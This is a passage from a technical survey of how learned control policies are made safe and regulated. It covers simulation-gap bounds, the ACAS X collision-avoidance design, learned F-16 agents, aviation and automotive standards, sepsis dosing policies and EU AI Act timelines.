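Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can change the decision. Suppose the operator thinks crash probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5% are equally likely for route B, accepts ordinary bad luck, and wants to be cautious only about her ignorance. If she uses the mean as the inner measure and CVaR at 50% as the outer one, she considers only the worse model. Route B averages 10.32 under that model, so she flies B. This is the right choice because B is better on average under both models. If she instead merges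 the two kinds of uncertainty into a single crash probability of 1% and applies CVaR at 50%, B scores 9.76 and she flies A.

Han and colleagues prove that their distribution converges to the true probabilities of the training environment. If that environment is a simulator, the agent grows more certain about the simulator, which leaves the outer measure less uncertainty to guard against. The simulator still differs from the real machine as much as before. The method can protect against this gap between simulation and reality only if the uncertainty reflects what engineers know about the real machine. Han and colleagues tested it on two simple problems and on hedging financial options, but not on robots.

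### Bounding the mismatch from paired data

Engineers can also measure the gap and include it in the model. For each state and action, a gap function gives an upper limit on how far the machine's next state can be from the model's prediction. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) constructs one in four steps.

1. They choose a dense set of states and actions and run both systems for one step from each, which gives pairs of next states.
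2. They train a neural network to output a number at least as large as the observed difference for every pair, and otherwise as small as possible.
3. They add a margin for the states and actions between the samples.
4. They design a new controller that meets its specification even if every step is off by as much as the gap function allows.

The margin in step 3 relies on Lipschitz continuity, which means the difference cannot change faster than a known rate as the state changes. For example, if the difference is 2 cm at a sampled state and changes by at most 0.3 cm per centimetre of change in the state, it is at most 3.5 cm at any state within 5 cm of the sample.

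This works like the safety margins for the drone and the wall, except that the engineer now derives the margin from measurements. If the gap function limits the position error to 3 cm per 0.1-second step, and stopping takes 15 steps, the controller has to keep an extra 45 cm of clearance. The guarantee then covers every machine whose behaviour stays within the measured limits, not just the modelled one.

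Sangeerth and Jagtap tested the method on a robot that can drive in any direction. In a detailed simulator, a controller designed for a simpler model steered the robot into an obstacle, while a controller that accounted for the gap between the model and the simulator avoided it. Collecting the data and solving the optimisation took about a day and a half.

The limits can be very loose, though. With the values in that experiment, the margin between samples is about 20 cm, and the learned part adds as much as 11 cm. The robot travels at most 30 cm along each axis in one step, so the permitted error can be as large as the movement. Denser sampling would reduce the margin but require more data.

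This method also treats the detailed simulator as free of randomness. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller based on an earlier gap function of this kind in a simulator with random effects. Over 1,000 runs from the same starting position, the robot collided 44 times. Their new gap function bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the average next state in the simulator, which they estimate from 1,000 repetitions for each state and action. With the new controller, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

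The new method assumes a limited set of actions, a limit on the variance of the simulator's next state, and, again, Lipschitz continuity. Contact can violate Lipschitz continuity, since a robot that touches a wall stops abruptly while one that passes a millimetre away keeps moving. The method is therefore least reliable for contact, which is one of the most common sources of the gap. The team also estimates the rates of change and the variance from data, so the guarantee depends on those estimates.

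The 95.95% guarantee that Sangeerth and colleagues report for this robot applies to its average path. Suppose a robot drives down the middle of a corridor with walls 1 m to each side. If half its runs drift 1.2 m to the left and half drift 1.2 m to the right, every run hits a wall, but the average path stays in the middle. Such a guarantee is risk-neutral in the same sense as expected return. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence of safety. By the method used earlier for failure-free runs, they give 99% confidence that the collision rate from that starting position, in that simulator, is below about 0.5%.

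The 95.95% figure is doubtful. With the tolerances and variances listed in the paper, the formula gives about 57%. The proof also bounds the chance of an error at one state and action at a time, then applies that bound as if it held for all of them at once. An engineer could not submit the figure as a certificate, although these faults may matter little in practice because the inequality behind the formula is very conservative and the measured averages are probably more accurate than it guarantees.

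Neither team used a physical robot. In both papers, a detailed simulator stands in for reality, and the gap function measures how much the simulator differs from a simpler model. Sangeerth and Jagtap plan to extend the method to the real world, where data will be the main obstacle. At the sampling density of the 2025 experiment, a square grid requires about 470 million pairs of states and actions. At 0.3 seconds each, a real robot would need more than four years of continuous driving, not counting the time to reposition it before each step. A physical test would have to use far fewer samples, which would mean wider margins or a much smaller range of states.

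## Aviation, road vehicles and medicine: required evidence and actual deployments

The evidence needed to deploy a learned policy differs by sector. Aviation has a numerical target, road transport mostly compares the machine with human drivers, and medicine relies on clinical trials. Regulators mainly judge the finished system, so in principle they can accept a policy trained to maximise expected return as readily as one trained to maximise CVaR.

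### One in a billion per flight hour

For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require any failure that could destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance on system safety defines this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The agencies also require that no single fault can cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

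The number comes from old accident statistics. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the rate equally among them gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. If the drone on route B makes ten-minute flights, it crashes 0.06 times per flight hour, which is 60 million times that limit.

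Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate, because by the same calculation as for the drone it would take about 4.6 billion flight hours without a failure. The world's jet airliners together fly a little over 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*), so the test would take them about 60 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the number of backups. This works for pumps and sensors, which break at random, but not for software mistakes, which are present from the first flight and appear whenever the right conditions occur. Regulators therefore examine how the manufacturer specified, wrote and tested the software. A learned policy is hard to assess this way because no engineer wrote down what each of its weights is for.

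### ACAS X: expected cost, then fifteen months of retuning

The rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners is already close to one per billion flight hours. Katz and colleagues put it at about one per 650 million flight hours, compared with one per 4 million for small private aircraft in the United States. Several layers of protection keep the airliners' rate low. Eastbound and westbound flights use different altitudes, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and an onboard system warns the pilots if both of these fail.

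Aircraft that carry a collision avoidance system today usually use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds. Simulations suggest it cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. But its rules interact in ways that are hard to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that one small update took nearly six years.

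Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table computed by dynamic programming. It has the same objective as risk-neutral reinforcement learning, although nobody trained it by trial and error. The developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process. For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a very large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The program works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the expected total penalty of every option in every state.

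The small costs matter because pilots stop trusting a system that alerts too often. If a collision costs 10,000 times as much as an alert, and later costs are ignored, the logic alerts whenever doing so would lower the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the best action just before an unavoidable collision is to issue no advisory, because an alert would add its own cost without preventing anything.

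The stored scores are already averages over future events. In flight, the system cannot measure the exact state, so it also averages the scores over the positions and speeds that the sensor readings make plausible. When several aircraft are close, it applies a worst-case rule across intruders to these risk-neutral scores. It finds each manoeuvre's lowest score against any intruder, then picks the manoeuvre whose lowest score is highest. Suppose a turn in either direction scores −60 against one intruder and −2 against the other, while flying straight on scores −40 against both. Adding the scores would favour a turn, at −62 compared with −80, but ACAS X flies straight on because −40 is better than −60.

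Holland and colleagues describe how the developers of ACAS X tuned its costs in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, the developers computed a new table, ran it through millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar data, and compared it with TCAS. They also replayed more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. When it fell short on one, they changed the costs that affected that measure or added a new cost. For example, the first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents, so the team raised the cost of alerts in general and added a cost for advisories that differed greatly from what the aircraft was already doing.

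In effect, the engineers did by hand what a Lagrange multiplier does automatically. A designer who works this way still needs a trustworthy simulator and requirements that cover everything important.

The main safety requirement concerns the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Of every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without a system, 36 remain with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. Alerts fell by 50% in the detailed results (59% in the abstract), and disruptive alerts fell by 28%.

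The developers separately counted the near collisions that the system itself causes, which an average like the risk ratio can hide. These make up about 16 of the 36 near collisions under TCAS and 8 of the 15 under ACAS X. ACAS X causes half as many as TCAS, but they are more than half of its total. Passengers who would have been safe without the system bear this risk, which is a good reason to examine it separately.

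The size of the improvement depends on the encounters simulated. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that, in nearly six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had about 20% fewer near collisions than TCAS, not 59% fewer. That paper also used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a collision avoidance system could fail. An agent that looks for failures can be useful even if it misses some, because engineers can check each one it finds.

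Besides simulation, the evidence included two series of flight tests with 279 scripted encounters, followed by nine months of flights across the United States, according to Katz and colleagues. The flights led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software. RTCA, a US standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Its standard contains the decision logic as program code, and manufacturers load the same table. After certification, each advisory triggers a radio message that lets regulators and researchers look for problems in service.

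At least in the version for airliners, a pilot still has to act on the policy's advice. This protects against some bad advice, but the pilot may also fail to follow good advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of TCAS, and two aircraft collided. Pilots must now give the collision-avoidance advisory priority over the controller's instructions.

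### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force have let learned agents fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (DARPA, 2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. They included what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first in-air combat tests between an F-16 flown by algorithms and one flown by a human.

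The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the aircraft never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight.

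In the Air Force announcement, Kohler does not say what the agents were trained to maximise. The closest public information comes from the simulated contest that preceded the flights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry, which used soft actor-critic and was therefore risk-neutral. That entry's design is not evidence about the agents that flew.

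The flights also do not show that the failure rate is low. Even if none of the 21 had needed an intervention, the formula for failure-free runs would show with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 20% of such flights need one. The formula also assumes that the policy stays the same, but Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the programme. The programme is better evidence that a safety pilot and a gradual increase in difficulty make such tests possible.

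An automatic safeguard could take over part of the safety pilot's job. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports September 2024 tests of one such safeguard, a filter based on control barrier functions, on the same aircraft. The tests show that the filter can run on a fighter, but because a human was flying, they don't show how well it would work with a learned policy that had come to depend on it.

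### EASA and the FAA on machine learning

EASA has not yet issued binding rules for learned policies. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies systems by their autonomy. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. An agent on the X-62A resembles Level 2 because a safety pilot watches it. A delivery drone that no one supervises in real time would be Level 3.

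EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within a declared set of operating conditions, including abnormal and extreme ones. The manufacturer must also account for the training data, because EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. For a policy trained in a simulator, the simulator largely takes the place of the data, so the manufacturer would presumably have to account for the simulator's errors too. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, useful alerts and a realistic chance to take over.

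EASA's first proposed rules date from November 2025 and cover Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reports that they deal with supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that includes reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments on it until August. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of September, the agency had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or issued a second one, which adapts the rules to particular areas of aviation.

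The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and the FAA plans to start with low-risk applications. If an agent has stopped learning, the regulator at least has a fixed system to test. The target of one in a billion still applies, and EASA states that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

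### Driverless cars and the arithmetic of miles

Regulators rarely set a target for cars as strict as the one for airliners. The EU's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which contain no such limit, so automated vehicles there are usually compared with human drivers.

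Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it meets that standard. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free runs, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. After any major software change, the earlier miles may no longer count.

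Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove with no one at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. At the average death rate for human drivers, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, with a 54% chance of none. The figures are therefore good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. They also come from Waymo itself and apply only to the streets and weather in which it chose to operate.

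Waymo has not published the full training objective for the software in these fleets, but its researchers have published related work. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining imitation with soft actor-critic and a reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. On the most difficult test scenarios, the combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

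This is probably because careful drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, so their records contain few examples of how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning in a simulator provides some. However, the training maximized expected return and the test was in simulation, so neither the objective nor the result shows how the software in cars on the road weights rare disasters.

Four standards are particularly relevant to such software. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. At its strictest level, it sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, but no equivalent target for a policy's decisions. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as designed and still cause harm, for instance by mistaking a white lorry for the sky. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 requires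 a structured argument from the manufacturer that the vehicle is safe, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so its last protection is usually to stop. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. This backup behaviour caused harm because the system had misclassified the type of crash. A designer who relies on a safe stop has to verify that it works in the unusual situations where it is needed.

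### Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Medicine has no general limit on failures per hour or per patient. Regulators weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms, so they may accept one that kills some patients if it saves many more. This is close to comparing average outcomes, though doctors also have duties to each patient.

The best-known learned treatment policy is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy learned from about 17,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The researchers grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, with a new decision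 every four hours. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, so apart from discounting, maximising the expected return was the same as maximising the probability of survival. The researchers estimated that the policy would do better than the doctors had. They also reported that in a second dataset, from other US hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

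No patient had received the policy's treatment, so the estimate depended on patients whose doctors happened to choose similar doses. If a doctor agrees with the policy 80% of the time on each of the 18 decisions made over three days, only 1.8% of patients match throughout, or about 300 out of 17,000. At 50% agreement, fewer than one patient would match. The usual method gives the other patients a small weight instead of none, but the estimate can still depend mainly on a few patients.

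*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) raises this problem and also warns about hidden causes. A doctor may give more of a drug because she can see that a patient is deteriorating. If the records don't show what she saw, the drug will look harmful, and a policy trained on them may withhold it from the patients who need it most. More records of the same kind would not correct this error.

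Average survival can also rise while some patients do worse. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 900 have a survival rate of 80% and the other 100, who have weak hearts, have a survival rate of 70%. A new policy that gives more fluid raises survival to 84% in the first group but lowers it to 50% in the second, because weak hearts cannot cope with the extra fluid. Overall survival rises from 79% to 80.6%, with 36 fewer deaths in the large group and 20 more in the small one.

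A risk-averse objective would not detect this. As in Go, the return has only two values, so the policy with more survivors scores at least as well on CVaR at every level, regardless of which patients survive. To protect the patients with weak hearts, the designer has to check survival in that group separately or make it a constraint. She can do this only if she has identified the group and the data include enough of these patients for a reliable estimate.

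Some of the sepsis team later tried to limit such harm directly. *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022) defines four kinds of hazardous dosing decision. The original policy made three of them less often than doctors did, with no clear difference on the fourth. The researchers then added penalties for these decisions to the reward and trained a new policy. In a test that again used past records, the new policy was safer on the same measures, with no loss in estimated performance.

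Reinforcement learning has been tested prospectively on a less dangerous problem. *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a trial in which a learned policy recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients under doctors' supervision. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so being in hospital may explain some of the improvement. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe episodes could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

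A trial for sepsis would have to be far larger. Detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 patients in each group under the usual statistical requirements. Testing whether a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients benefits equally would take about ten times as many.

### The new dates in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements such as risk management, good data and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that for AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. For other uses, such as recruitment and border control, they apply from 2 December 2027.

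Medical devices fall under the Act's full high-risk requirements, so the delay directly affects a company that sells a dosing policy as part of a regulated device. For motor vehicles and civil aviation, the Act leaves most of the detail to each sector's own legislation. EASA's November 2025 proposal is one step toward supplying that detail for aviation.

Systems already in service before the new date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using a dosing policy put into service in 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the manufacturer doesn't change the design significantly. This gives manufacturers some reason not to retrain a policy whose data have become outdated. Device, vehicle and aviation rules still apply in the meantime, so the delay doesn't leave these systems unregulated.

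### Who bears the risk, and whether the system can stop

The people who could die have a different relationship to whoever chooses the objective in each field. Airline passengers share the risk with the crew, and the manufacturer knows that one crash could ground the whole fleet. A robotaxi's passengers choose to ride in it, but it also endangers pedestrians who made no such choice. A sepsis patient bears the risk of the treatment and stands to gain from it, which makes expected survival easier to defend as the objective. Even so, she would want an estimate for patients like her rather than the hospital average.

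An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a learned policy needs another pilot or controller ready to take over. A car can usually stop, although the Cruise accident shows that doing so safely requires judgement. A doctor can ignore a recommended dose, but she must then choose another or give nothing, which also has consequences. She has more time to object than a pilot or driver, but may find it harder to tell that a recommendation is wrong, because doctors themselves disagree about the right dose.

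Aviation has plenty of real data, but collisions are so rare that engineers learn mostly from near misses and simulations. Driverless fleets produce direct evidence from millions of miles of driving. In Waymo's published study, this was enough to compare injuries but not yet deaths. Hospitals record many deaths, but their records don't show how the same patient would have fared with a different dose, and a treatment policy has to get that right.
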